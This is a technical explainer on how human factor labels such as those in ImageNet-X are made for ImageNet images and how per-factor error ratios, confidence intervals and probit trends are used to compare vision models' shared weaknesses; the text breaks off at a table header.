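# Human factor labels on real test images, and the failure factors that vision models share

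## Why test images are labelled by factor

Factor labels are labels people give test photographs to record how each one differs from a typical picture of its class. Each kind of difference is called a factor of variation, or factor for short. Suppose most pictures of bicycles show the whole bicycle from the side, in daylight. If a photograph shows a bicycle from above, at dusk, with a parked car in front of one wheel, an annotator would mark pose, lighting and occlusion (another object hides part of the bicycle). Researchers use the labels to find out which kinds of picture an image classifier gets wrong, and whether other classifiers get the same kinds wrong.

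### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

Most of this work uses ImageNet-1k, the dataset of a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They chose 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and image search engines, and paid crowd workers to vote on whether each picture contained the class. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so researchers normally report results on the validation set. Some classes are broad, such as "restaurant", and others are very narrow, including well over a hundred breeds of dog.

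Every image has exactly one official class. A classifier gives each of the 1,000 classes a score, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the highest-scoring class is the official one. The competition ranked entries by a more lenient top-5 measure, which accepts an answer if the official class is among the model's five best guesses. The organisers did not want to penalise a model for naming another object that was in the image, such as a keyboard or mouse in a photograph of a desk. Top-1 accuracy is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, although they judge about 12% of the official labels to be wrong.

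### The model families

A model family is a group of models that share an architecture or a training method. The two are separate choices, so one model can belong to two families. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) notes, for example, that MoCo-v1 has the same ResNet-50 architecture as many ordinary classifiers but was trained without class labels.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and stack many layers so that later layers respond to larger patterns. They became the dominant approach in 2012, when AlexNet, built by a team from Toronto, won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Later convolutional networks included GoogLeNet and the ResNets.

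Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and in each layer every patch can use information from all the others. The design doesn't favour neighbouring patches, so the network has to learn from data much of what is built into a convolutional network.

Self-supervised models learn from images without human labels. In masked-image training, the network learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. In self-distillation, the method behind the DINO models, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image (described briefly in *PoseBench*, 2026). Because these models are not trained on class names, researchers usually test them on ImageNet by freezing the model and training a single linear layer on its output with the labelled training images. This is called linear probing.

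CLIP models learn from pictures paired with captions. One network encodes the image, another encodes the text, and training pulls the encodings of matching pairs together. This allows "zero-shot" classification, meaning classification without training on the test classes. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes, the classifier puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {object}", encodes the sentences and the image, and chooses the class whose sentence encoding is closest to the image encoding. The score depends a good deal on the test method. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) gives 68.4% on ImageNet for one large CLIP model tested zero-shot and 86.6% for DINOv2 with a linear probe, but newer CLIP-type models reach 89% with a linear probe too.

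The families overlap. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) classifies the model EVA-02 under masked-image training, although EVA-02 learns to predict a CLIP model's features for the masked parts of an image.

### Equal accuracy, different failures

Two hypothetical classifiers label the same test set of 1,000 photographs. The object is partly hidden in 100 of them and in an odd pose in another 100, and the other 800 are ordinary. Classifier A gets 80 of the occluded pictures and 20 of the odd poses wrong, while classifier B gets 20 of the occluded pictures and 80 of the odd poses wrong. Both also get 100 of the ordinary pictures wrong, so each makes 200 mistakes and has a top-1 accuracy of 80%. B is clearly the better choice for a camera watching crowded shop shelves, and A is better for a conveyor belt on which parts lie at any angle but seldom overlap.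 Extra training pictures of half-hidden objects would help A a lot and B very little.

This has become a practical matter because accuracy separates the leading models less and less. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports validation scores of 89.5% for the best supervised model in its comparison, 89.3% for the best CLIP-type model and 88.4% for the best self-supervised model, though the supervised figure comes from a slightly different protocol. A few months later, *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reported 89.3% as a new record for linear probing. Yet models with similar validation scores can differ more on other images. SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model, beats DINOv3 by 0.7 points on the validation set, but on artificially damaged copies of the images it has an error score of 30.0 against DINOv3's 19.6, where lower is better.

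### Four ways to find out why a model fails

Researchers can corrupt existing images, render synthetic ones, take new photographs, or label the photographs they already have.

The easiest way to test a single factor is to corrupt existing images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, motion blur, fog, frost and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. The error scores for SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 come from the resulting test set, ImageNet-C. Each photograph exists with and without the fog, so if a model gets only the foggy copy wrong, the fog caused the error. But the software only alters pixels, so it can't show a chair from a different angle. Image editing can change a little more. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) lists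 one edited test set, ImageNet-E, that alters the background, size, position and direction of objects from 373 classes.

Galella and colleagues generate the whole scene by computer. They collected 2,618 three-dimensional object models from 560 ImageNet classes and wrote software that renders them under nine independent settings: four for the camera, three for the light and two for the background colour. For their main experiment, they took objects from 100 classes and rendered each one 5,000 times, varying the settings together. They then fitted a regression to predict, from the settings, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Camera distance and camera elevation were among the three strongest predictors in all 20 convolutional and transformer models they tested. They also found that ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, much like the invented classifiers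 A and B, match in accuracy but differ markedly in how much background saturation and light power affect them.

Rendering gives more control over pose and viewpoint than any other approach, but it has its own limits. Galella and colleagues cannot yet vary occlusion, texture or surrounding objects. Their collection covers only about 13% of ImageNet's mammal classes, and all 20 models were trained on ImageNet-1k labels, which leaves out self-supervised and CLIP models. How strongly a factor predicts failure also depends on the range the experimenter chooses for it. For example, letting the camera move back to eight times its nearest distance produces many images with tiny objects. The ranking of factors therefore partly reflects the chosen ranges. Extreme distances may be rare in photographs that people took for their own reasons.

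New photographs avoid the artificial look. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected a test set of real objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a model could not rely on a kitchen background, for example, to recognise a frying pan. Performance dropped by 40 to 45% compared with other benchmarks. The drop is smaller for newer models. Siméoni and colleagues report ObjectNet scores of 79.0% for DINOv3 and 80.2% for the best CLIP-type model, roughly nine points below the same models' ImageNet scores, though the two test sets do not cover the same classes (ObjectNet shares 113 with ImageNet). It is hard to tell what causes such a drop, because background, angle and rotation all change together from one photograph to the next. Galella and colleagues object that nobody can vary one of these factors while holding the rest fixed.

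The remaining option is for people to label the factors in each image of an existing test set. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) does this for the whole ImageNet validation set, using sixteen factors. The pictures are real, all 1,000 classes are present, and anyone who has stored a model's predictions can sort them by factor without running the model again. The labels can also cover differences that no filter can add to a picture, such as an unusual breed or subtype of the class.

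Labelling real images by factor is laborious. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) notes that factor labels are trivial to obtain for synthetic data, where the software already holds them, but hard to obtain for real images. A more serious problem is that factors in real photographs often occur together and can't be controlled separately. For example, an animal far from the camera looks small, and grass often hides its legs as well. If a model fails on such pictures, the labels show that failure is associated with size and occlusion, but not which of the two caused it. Adding factor labels to an existing test set also leaves its original class labels in place, so where the class label is wrong, a model that names the object correctly is counted as failing.

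Corrupting or rendering images gives researchers enough control to show that a factor causes failures, but only for a limited list of factors. Labelling can show which factors are associated with failures in the real photographs that the field uses to rank models, so researchers looking for shared weaknesses have relied heavily on it.

### Early error analyses

Labelling test images by factor is older than the models that people now test this way. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) studied object detection, in which a program must draw a box around each object as well as name it. The study used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of roughly 10,000 Flickr photographs with 20 kinds of object. For seven of those kinds, one of the three authors recorded by hand each object's degree of occlusion on a four-step scale and which of its sides and parts were visible.

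They then scored two types of detector separately on each subset. One detector scored 0.49 (out of 1) on aeroplanes in full view, 0.23 on slightly hidden ones, 0.08 on moderately hidden ones and 0.00 on heavily hidden ones. Yet eliminating the errors caused by occlusion would have raised the overall score by 0.05 or less, because heavily hidden objects were rare in the photographs. Better detection of small objects could have raised it by about 0.17. A factor can therefore greatly lower scores where it occurs but have little effect on the average. Hoiem and colleagues worried that good work on occlusion would look unpromising for this reason.

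Hoiem and colleagues found that slightly hidden bicycles were easier to detect than bicycles in full view, apparently because bicycles in photographs usually are slightly hidden. The detectors did worse when an object departed from its typical picture, even if that made it easier to see. The two types of detector also seemed to vary in similar ways, and the paper suggested that some objects may simply be harder to recognise. Both types relied on hand-designed image features and are long obsolete, but researchers have made the same observation about every later generation of models.

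Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting avocados to zucchinis*, adopted the method for ImageNet and named Hoiem's work as their inspiration. The 2014 challenge paper went further, with human ratings of each class (not each image) for properties such as texture and rigidity. One of its results shows how entangled factors can mislead. Using the best competition entry for each class, the researchers found 93.2% accuracy on rigid objects and 95.7% on deformable ones. But deformable things are mostly animals and rigid things are mostly man-made, and the difference largely disappeared once the researchers separated natural from man-made classes.

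The same paper reports a hand inspection of the mistakes that GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, made on 1,500 test images. Of these mistakes, 24% involved pictures with several objects and no clear subject, 21% involved very small or thin objects, and 13% involved photographs with a colour or contrast filter. About 6% involved drawings, toys and other abstract versions of the object. Extreme close-ups, unusual viewpoints and heavy occlusion appeared less often among the mistakes. None of the mistakes that a trained human annotator made on the same images were due to small or thin objects.

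This is thin evidence about present models, because it covers one network from 2014 and only about a hundred mistakes. Even a larger sample of mistakes would not show which factors the model is especially weak on. If 21% of the errors involve small or thin objects, those objects are a special weakness only if they make up less than 21% of all the images. To find that share, people also have to label the images that the model got right.

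Labels on every image make it possible to track how failures change as models improve. A new model that makes half as many mistakes as an old one may have halved them on hidden objects, odd poses and ordinary pictures alike, or it may have nearly stopped failing on hidden objects while remaining as bad as ever on odd poses. Early results leaned towards even progress. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that between AlexNet and ResNet-50 the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, while the additional errors caused by corruption hardly changed. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that a ResNet and a vision transformer, despite their different designs, had learned to tolerate shifts and changes of scale to a similar degree, and traced this mainly to the training data. Neither study had factor labels for its photographs, so neither could be used to determine whether rising accuracy changes the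 pattern of failures across pose, occlusion and background in real pictures or only reduces their number.

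## How the ImageNet-X labels were made and what they mean

Idrissi and colleagues built ImageNet-X by having people annotate all 50,000 validation images and a random 12,000 training images. The researchers found it hard to label what varies in a photograph from that photograph alone, since a cow on sand is unusual only if most pictures of cows show grass. So annotators saw each photograph beside three reference pictures of the same class and recorded how it differed from them.

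### From three prototypes to one top factor

Idrissi and colleagues selected the reference pictures, called prototype images, using a model's predictions rather than human judgments of what is typical. For each class, they took the three images that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest predicted probability.

A trained annotator then compared the sample image with the three prototypes and filled in a form. The form had sixteen boxes, one per factor, and the annotator could tick any number of them. The annotator also explained the ticks in free text and summarized the main difference in one word.

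Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the form with an image of a cow standing in water at a beach. The annotator ticked six boxes: pose, partial view, blocked by another object, small in the frame, background and colour. The other ten, including texture, lighting and subcategory, were left empty. The annotator also wrote the description "cow in water at the beach" and the summary "beach, far-away".

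Annotators made 118,203 ticks across the validation set, or about 2.4 per image. Many were for slight changes, since two photographs of a cow hardly ever share a background or an exact pose. To isolate the main change, Idrissi and colleagues reduced the ticks to a single top factor per image. They used a pretrained language model from spaCy, a text-processing library, to turn each free-text description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then compared this embedding with those of the factors the annotator had ticked and kept the closest factor.

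For the cow, only one of the six ticks remains. It is probably background, because the description is about the surroundings, but the paper doesn't report which factor the software chose. If so, the picture would no longer count as one with a small or partly hidden object in any analysis by top factor, even though "far-away" was one of the two things the annotator wrote down as the main difference.

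### The sixteen factors

The table shortens the definitions in the paper's appendix. "All ticked" is the number of validation images on which an annotator ticked the factor, and "top factor" is the number for which the software kept that factor.

| Factor | Difference from the prototypes | All ticked | Top factor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pose | Different pose, or a different position in the frame | 39,862 | 15,031 |
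| Background | Different background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Pattern | Different pattern on the object, such as stripes | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Colour | Different colour of the object | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | A distinct type or breed within the class | 3,606 | 586 |
| Smaller | The object fills only a small part of the scene | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Shape | Different shape of the object | 1,889 | 675 |
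| Multiple objects | At least one other prominent object in the image | 1,837 | 41 |
| Partial view | The edge of the frame cuts off part of the object | 1,504 | 640 |
| Texture | Different texture, as on a shorn sheep | 878 | 283 |
| Style | Different style of the whole image, such as a sketch | 574 | 44 |
| Darker | Darker lighting | 515 | 123 |
| Larger | The object dominates the image | 390 | 151 |
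| Object blocking | Another object hides part of the object | 219 | 80 |
| Person blocking | A person or body part, such as a hand, hides part of the object | 105 | 60 |
| Brighter | Brighter lighting | 95 | 45 |

The counts are very uneven. Annotators ticked pose on 80% of the images and background on 71%. Among images with a top factor, pose and background are each the top factor for about a third, and pose, background, colour and pattern together account for 91%. The remaining 4,177 images are divided among the other twelve factors. These include texture, subcategory and the two kinds of blocking, which surveys most often report as shared weaknesses of vision models. Only 41 images have multiple objects as their top factor, so one more correct or incorrect prediction changes a model's accuracy on that group by 2.4 percentage points.

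Idrissi and colleagues also tested whether sixteen factors were enough. They listed the twenty most common one-word summaries, among them "close-up", "top-view", "grass", "black", "facing-left" and "trees", and found that all of them fall under an existing factor. This is only mild support for the list, because the annotators wrote their summaries just after reading the sixteen options, and some of the most common words ("pattern", "color", "background") are names of those options. The list could also lack a factor that is rare but hard for models, such as motion blur or a reflection in a mirror, because a rare factor might not appear among the twenty most common words.

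### What a tick leaves out

A tick records a difference from the three prototype pictures of a class, so the same photograph could get different ticks with other prototypes. A black animal gets a tick for colour if all three prototypes show brown ones, but it may not if one of them is black. If the prototype bicycles are slightly hidden, like most of those that Hoiem and colleagues studied, an annotator has no reason to tick a blocking factor for another slightly hidden bicycle. An empty box therefore means only that the annotator saw no notable difference from the prototypes, and the object may still be partly hidden.

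A tick also doesn't show how strongly a factor applies. A cup with a finger across its handle and a cup almost entirely inside a fist both count as person blocking. This loses important information that the four-step scale of Hoiem and colleagues kept, since their detectors did far worse on heavily hidden objects than on slightly hidden ones. The boxes don't record the direction of a difference either. If colour is ticked, only the free text might show that the object was blue.

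Pose needs the most care, because its definition also covers a change of position within the frame. An annotator can tick pose when a dog sits the same way in two photographs but is in the middle of one and near the left edge of the other. Such a shift should be fairly easy for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image. The category also covers everything from a dog facing left to a bus lying on its side, and these cases can only be separated by reading the descriptions. The pose group contains 80% of the images, so it is close to the whole validation set. High accuracy on it is weak evidence that a model recognizes objects from unusual viewpoints, and doesn't conflict with Galella and colleagues' finding that camera elevation strongly affects model scores on rendered objects.

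Annotators ticked the "multiple objects" factor on 3.7% of the validation images. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the same images from scratch, they found that 33.3% needed more than one class label. Wrong class labels explain little of this gap, because Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the same relabelling and counted 30% of the images as having both a correct official label and several labelled objects.

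Different definitions explain some of it. Volkov and colleagues asked for every object that stands out on first viewing and belongs to an ImageNet class, and one object can have several valid labels. One photograph with the official label "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including the keyboard, the desk and a hooded sweatshirt. An ImageNet-X annotator would look for another prominent object that sets the picture apart from the prototypes. If the prototype mice also lie beside keyboards, a keyboard would not count. Annotators probably also missed some cases. Idrissi and colleagues print a sample annotation for a sea lion with the comment "Far-view, red ball", but the listed factors are pose, small size and background, not multiple objects. The multiple-objects group is therefore a small selection from the crowded pictures in ImageNet, and many of the rest are among the images not marked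 for multiple objects.

### Factors overlap with each other and with classes

Some factors tend to occur on the same images. Idrissi and colleagues computed rank correlations between the ticks, where 0 means no association and 1 means two factors always occur together. The highest values are about 0.21 for colour and pattern, 0.18 for larger and partial view, and 0.13 for subcategory and shape. They call these factors "slightly correlated".

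Correlations understate the overlap between rare factors. Annotators ticked larger on 390 images and partial view on 1,504, so a correlation of 0.18 means that more than a third of the images ticked for larger are also ticked for partial view, compared with 3% of all images. This makes sense because an object that fills the frame often extends past its edge. By the same calculation, about a quarter of the images ticked for shape are also ticked for subcategory, compared with 7% of all images. If a model does badly on both groups, both results may reflect the same weakness.

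Factors also vary with the kind of object. Idrissi and colleagues used the WordNet hierarchy to sort the 1,000 classes into 17 broad groups, such as dogs, birds, furniture and commodities (clothing and home appliances). Photographs of dogs have more ticks for pose and background than other images, and fewer for pattern, colour, shape, small size and subcategory. Commodities have more ticks for pattern and colour and fewer for pose. A likely reason is that most of ImageNet's dog classes are single breeds, so the dogs within a class look much alike, while a class of clothing can include any print or colour.

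The images in a factor group are therefore not a cross-section of ImageNet. A model that does poorly on clothing and well on dogs will tend to look weak on colour and pattern and strong on pose, even if none of these factors affects its accuracy. Russakovsky and colleagues had the same problem with rigid and deformable objects. Comparing images within one class or one broad group would reduce the problem, but few of the rarer factors have enough images for that. A group of 80 images, for example, can cover at most 80 of the 1,000 classes.

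### Prototypes chosen by a model

Because the prototypes were chosen using ResNet-50, the labels might describe how a picture differs from those that are easy for that network, and different pictures might be easy for other models. Idrissi and colleagues checked this with 115 models that are more accurate than ResNet-50. These models classified the prototypes correctly 99.4% of the time on average, or about 18 mistakes on 3,000 images. They concluded that all good models seem to agree on these prototypes.

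The check shows that the prototypes are easy for other models too. It doesn't show that other models would have chosen the same three, since most classes probably contain many pictures that every good model gets right. It also can't show that people would find the prototypes typical. The selection rule doesn't require the three pictures to differ, so they could all be close-ups from above, and then every side view in the class would get a tick for pose.

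The labels are also mildly circular. Annotators described how images differ from pictures that models classify easily, so some link between the labels and model errors is expected. This calls for caution about the claim that departures from the prototypes cause trouble at all. It matters less for comparisons between factors, because it doesn't determine which factors are hard. A departure in pose could have hurt models more or less than a departure in texture, and annotators weren't told, at least on the form, whether any model had classified the sample image correctly.

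### One annotator per image

Idrissi and colleagues trained the annotators and had several people review a subset of the images, then had a single person label each image. They don't report how often the reviewers agreed, so nobody can work out an error rate from the paper. In the paper's datasheet, a standard form describing how a dataset was made, they mention the single annotator and write that there are "no other redundancies or sources of errors", which is hard to believe of any large labelling project. Volkov and colleagues worked with trained annotators who were in constant contact with one another, but still had to revise their guidelines repeatedly as new edge cases came up. They argue that nobody can annotate ImageNet properly in a single pass.

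Careless ticks affect rare factors most. If annotators wrongly ticked object blocking on just one image in 200, they would add about 250 false ticks, more than the factor's total of 219. The same error rate would hardly change the much larger pose group. Random mistakes mix ordinary images into a factor's group and make the factor look less harmful than it is. Systematic mistakes are worse, because they could make a factor look harder or easier than it is for every model.

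One kind of systematic mistake comes from wrong class labels. Annotators compared each image with the prototypes of its official class, even when that class was wrong, as it is for 11.1% of the validation images by Guo's count. They had no box for "wrong class", so they may have marked some of these images as subcategory. The ImageNet-X paper's own example of a subcategory is a minivan within the class of cars, although minivan is a separate ImageNet class. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) reused the procedure on household photographs and added a question about whether the annotator agreed with the class label.

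### Top factors chosen by software

The choice of a top factor adds more uncertainty, because it depends on how annotators phrased their comments. Of the 118,203 ticks, 46,027 (39%) were chosen as top factors. If the software had picked at random among the ticks on each image, the share would have been roughly 39% for most factors, and somewhat lower for those that usually occur with many others. The actual share was 57% for "person blocking" and 51% for "smaller", but only 16% for "subcategory", 8% for "style" and 2% for "multiple objects".

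Another prominent object is labeled the main difference in only 41 of the 1,837 pictures where an annotator noticed one. That count seems too low, probably because of how annotators worded their descriptions. People describe a second object by naming it, as in "red ball", and such words are not especially close in meaning to "multiple objects". The top-factor version of this group may therefore consist largely of images whose annotators used particular wording.

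The *ImagenetX* page on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, documents the released toolkit and includes four sample annotations. They show how loosely the top factor can match what the annotator wrote. One image has the description "the bridge is brown" and the summary "rare view". Its top factor is pose, which fits the summary but not the description. A photograph of a magnetic compass "on the bronze container" has pattern as its top factor, though the annotator wrote nothing about a pattern. The annotators may not have ticked a better-fitting factor in these two cases. A sepia photograph of a tiger has colour as its top factor, which is reasonable, although style would have been too. Four samples can't establish how common mismatches are.

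In the remaining sample, the annotator ticked "background", "larger" and "pose" for a close-up of a pan-fried sea bass, and the software kept "larger", which matches the comment well. But the image's official class is 762, "restaurant". The annotator compared a plate of fish with three prototypes of a restaurant, and the resulting label describes the size of the fish. If a model answers with the name of a food, the mistake will count as a failure on large objects.

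### Gaps in the published counts

About 4,000 validation images (8%) and 771 training images (6%) appear to have no top factor, because the published counts add up to only 46,027 of the 50,000 validation images and 11,229 of the 12,000 training images. Images without any ticks can't easily explain these gaps, since Idrissi and colleagues write that there are very few of them. Some images may also lack comments, which would leave no text to compare. The 3,000 prototypes might account for part of the validation gap if they come from the validation set and so had nothing to be compared with, but that would not explain the training gap. Any analysis by top factor leaves these images out, and it is unclear whether they are harder or easier than the rest.

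A larger discrepancy is between Idrissi and colleagues' counts and their conclusion that the training and validation sets vary in the same ways. They labelled 12,000 training images to check this, and the counts support it for only some factors. Pose, background, pattern and colour are the four most common factors in both sets, in that order. Annotators ticked partial view on 3.0% of the images in both sets, and multiple objects on 3.9% of the training images and 3.7% of the validation images. But they ticked pattern on 57% of the training images (6,871 of 12,000) and only 31% of the validation images. Background rises from 71% in the validation set to 80% in the training set, smaller from 5.7% to 9.9%, and style from 1.1% to 3.0%.

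Chance can't produce a gap of 26 points in samples of this size; even a two-point gap would be surprising. For their statistical test, Idrissi and colleagues report that they "cannot reject the null hypothesis that the two distributions differ (with p < 0.01)". The null hypothesis in such a test is normally that the two distributions are the same, and a p-value below 0.01 is a reason to reject it. Read that way, the result is evidence that the sets differ, as the raw counts also suggest.

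The pictures in the two sets may differ somewhat, but patterned objects are unlikely to be nearly twice as common in one set as in the other. The annotators probably worked differently in the two rounds. The form changed in at least one way, since the version for the training images had separate boxes for pose and for the subject's location, which Idrissi and colleagues later merged. That change has no obvious connection with pattern, but other instructions or the annotators themselves may also have changed.

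The released toolkit and the Facebook Research project page don't mention the missing top factors or the gap in pattern. The toolkit includes four annotation files, one with all ticks and one with top factors for each of the two image sets, and the project page explains how to load them. Researchers who compare models only on the validation images avoid the mismatch between the two rounds, because every model is tested against the same ticks. But if the rate for a common factor like pattern can nearly double between two rounds of the same project, the number of ticks depends heavily on the annotators' habits, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a factor occurs in ImageNet.

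## Measuring a model's weakness on a factor

Measuring a model's weakness on a factor is harder than counting its errors on images with that factor, because the error count also depends on the model's overall accuracy and on which images happen to have the factor.

### Factor accuracy and the error ratio

Factor accuracy is the share of images with a given factor label that the model classifies correctly:

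factor accuracy = correctly classified images with the factor / all images with the factor

A factor accuracy of 66% is poor for a model that gets 84% of all images right, but normal for one that gets 66% right overall. Idrissi and colleagues therefore compare error rates:

error ratio = (1 − factor accuracy) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 2 means that the model fails twice as often on images with the factor as on the whole validation set. A ratio below 1 means that the factor's images are easier than average. A model's ratios across all factors form its error profile, and Idrissi and colleagues call a model perfectly robust if every ratio is 1.

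Bayes' rule gives a second way to read the ratio. The rule states that

P(error | factor) = P(factor | error) × P(error) / P(factor)

where P(error | factor) is the error rate on images with the factor, and P(factor | error) is the share of the model's errors that have the factor. Dividing both sides by P(error) gives

error ratio = P(error | factor) / P(error) = P(factor | error) / P(factor)

For example, suppose a model with 84% overall accuracy misclassifies 27 of the 80 images whose top factor is object blocking. Its error rate on those images is 33.75%, about 2.1 times its overall error rate of 16%. Comparing shares gives the same ratio, since those images make up 0.16% of the validation set and 0.34% of the model's 8,000 errors. These numbers are realistic, as Idrissi and colleagues report ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 on texture, occlusion and subcategory for a vision transformer with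 84% accuracy.

Some results give the ratio minus 1, so 0 is average and −1 means no errors at all. In their appendix, Idrissi and colleagues describe the same transformer's weaknesses as "+1.02-1.11x", which means it fails about twice as often as average. A reader who took +1.1 for the ratio itself would wrongly conclude that the model had almost no special weakness.

### The ratios must average 1

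If the 3,973 validation images without a top factor count as a group of their own, every image belongs to exactly one group, and the errors in the groups add up to the model's total errors. Dividing by that total gives

sum over all groups of (share of images × error ratio) = 1

A factor that covers almost a third of the images, as pose and background each do, therefore can't have a high ratio unless the model does much better on everything else. Its images also raise the overall error rate, which is the denominator of its own ratio. If a model failed twice as often on pose images as on all other images, its pose ratio would be only 1.54. The same handicap on object blocking would give 2.00. With all ticks instead of top factors, the limit is much tighter. Annotators ticked pose on 80% of the images, so the pose ratio can't exceed 1.25 even if every error is on a pose image. (The ratios also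 no longer have to average 1, because the groups overlap.)

One of pose, background, colour and pattern is the top factor in 84% of validation images, so the ratios for these four factors must average close to 1 unless the other groups' ratios are extreme. If the twelve rarer factors averaged 1.8 and the images without a top factor averaged 1, the four common factors would average 0.92. A bar chart with one bar per factor can therefore show most factors well above 1. This arithmetic doesn't explain why the rare factors tend to be above 1.

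### Sampling error on 80 images

The ratio of 2.1 exactly describes how the model did on those 80 images, but researchers usually want to know how it does on partly hidden objects in general. Another 80 photographs would have given a different count, and just one more error would raise the ratio by 0.08.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a measured rate. The textbook interval, based on the central limit theorem, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated right-or-wrong data. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when a model makes no mistakes, so for a model that got all 45 "brighter" images right, it would treat the true error rate as known to be zero. Bowyer and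 colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals scored best on simulated data of this kind.

For an observed error rate p on n images, the 95% Wilson interval is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 27 errors on 80 images, the interval for the error rate is 24.3% to 44.6%. Dividing by the overall error rate of 16% gives an error ratio between about 1.5 and 2.8. The overall rate comes from 50,000 images and is uncertain by only about 0.3 points, so treating it as exact makes little difference. The model is probably worse than average on blocked objects, but the weakness could be moderate or severe.

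Suppose the same model gets 1,924 of the 15,031 pose images wrong. The error rate is 12.8%, the ratio is 0.80, and the interval runs from 0.77 to 0.83. This interval is almost twenty times narrower than the one for object blocking. It is probably somewhat too narrow, because the formula assumes that the images are independent, and a model that confuses two breeds of dog will get many pictures of those breeds wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignored this kind of clustering contained the true value less often than they should.

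Very small groups can reach either end of a ranking by luck. A model with 16% error overall and no special trouble with multiple objects would be expected to get six or seven of that factor's 41 images wrong. Four or nine errors would be unremarkable, but they would give ratios of 0.6 and 1.4. A profile also has sixteen intervals, and if they were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one missed the true value. The factor at the top of a single model's ranking is probably there partly by luck.

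### Why hundreds of models are not hundreds of confirmations

A pattern shared by hundreds of models can still come from the particular images they were tested on. Idrissi and colleagues plot 209 models in one comparison, which makes 16,720 predictions on the object-blocking images, but those predictions cover only 80 photographs. If the objects in those photographs happen to be unusually well hidden, all 209 models will do badly.

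*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) reports that pairs of ImageNet models are both right or both wrong on an image about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if they made their mistakes independently. For two models with 75% accuracy, this rate would be 62.5% under independence, so a 25-point increase would give 87.5%. The correlation between their errors would then be about 0.67. Averaging over 209 models with that correlation reduces sampling error only as much as averaging over 1.5 models, each tested on a separate set of 80 photographs. The interval for the average ratio would still be about four fifths as wide as the interval for one model.

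The 66 models behind these figures date from 2019 or earlier, and newer families may be less alike. But the effect also appears in language models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) measured the difficulty of language benchmark questions using ten models, and these measurements closely predicted how difficult the questions were for a separate set of models.

Agreement among many models shows that these 80 images aren't hard just because of one network's quirk. Only tests on new photographs can show whether other images of blocked objects are equally hard for models.

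Testing two models on the same images makes it easier to tell which is better. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, the difficulty of each test item affects both models and largely cancels out. Suppose one model makes 27 errors on the 80 images and another makes 20. If the models saw separate sets of images, chance could easily produce that difference. But if they saw the same images and share 19 errors, then only the first fails on eight images and only the second fails on one. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

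### Drift as overall accuracy rises

Error ratios also change as models improve, even when images with a factor stay just as hard relative to other images. This is easier to see on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where one percentage point is a large part of the remaining error.

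Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used the probit scale in *Accuracy on the Line* because a straight trend in plain accuracy must eventually hit 0% or 100%. They plotted 219 models' accuracies on ImageNet against their accuracies on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes. A straight line on the probit scale explained 99.6% of the variation. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that probit and logit (the logarithm of the odds of being right) fit almost equally well, at 99.5% and 99.6%, compared with 98.4% for plain accuracy.

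*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers a simple model of how such lines could arise. Every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in a set of images follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

probit(accuracy) = (skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

Suppose the images with some factor are harder on average than the full test set, but their difficulty has the same spread. Then the gap on the probit scale between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on those images is the same for every model, however skilled. The paper presents this as an illustration, not the true explanation, but a fixed gap is a sensible baseline for a factor that gets neither relatively easier nor harder.

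The first row of the table shows a model with 70% overall accuracy and an error ratio of 1.5. Its gap on the probit scale is 0.40 and stays the same in every later row.

| Overall accuracy | Factor accuracy | Difference in points | Error ratio |
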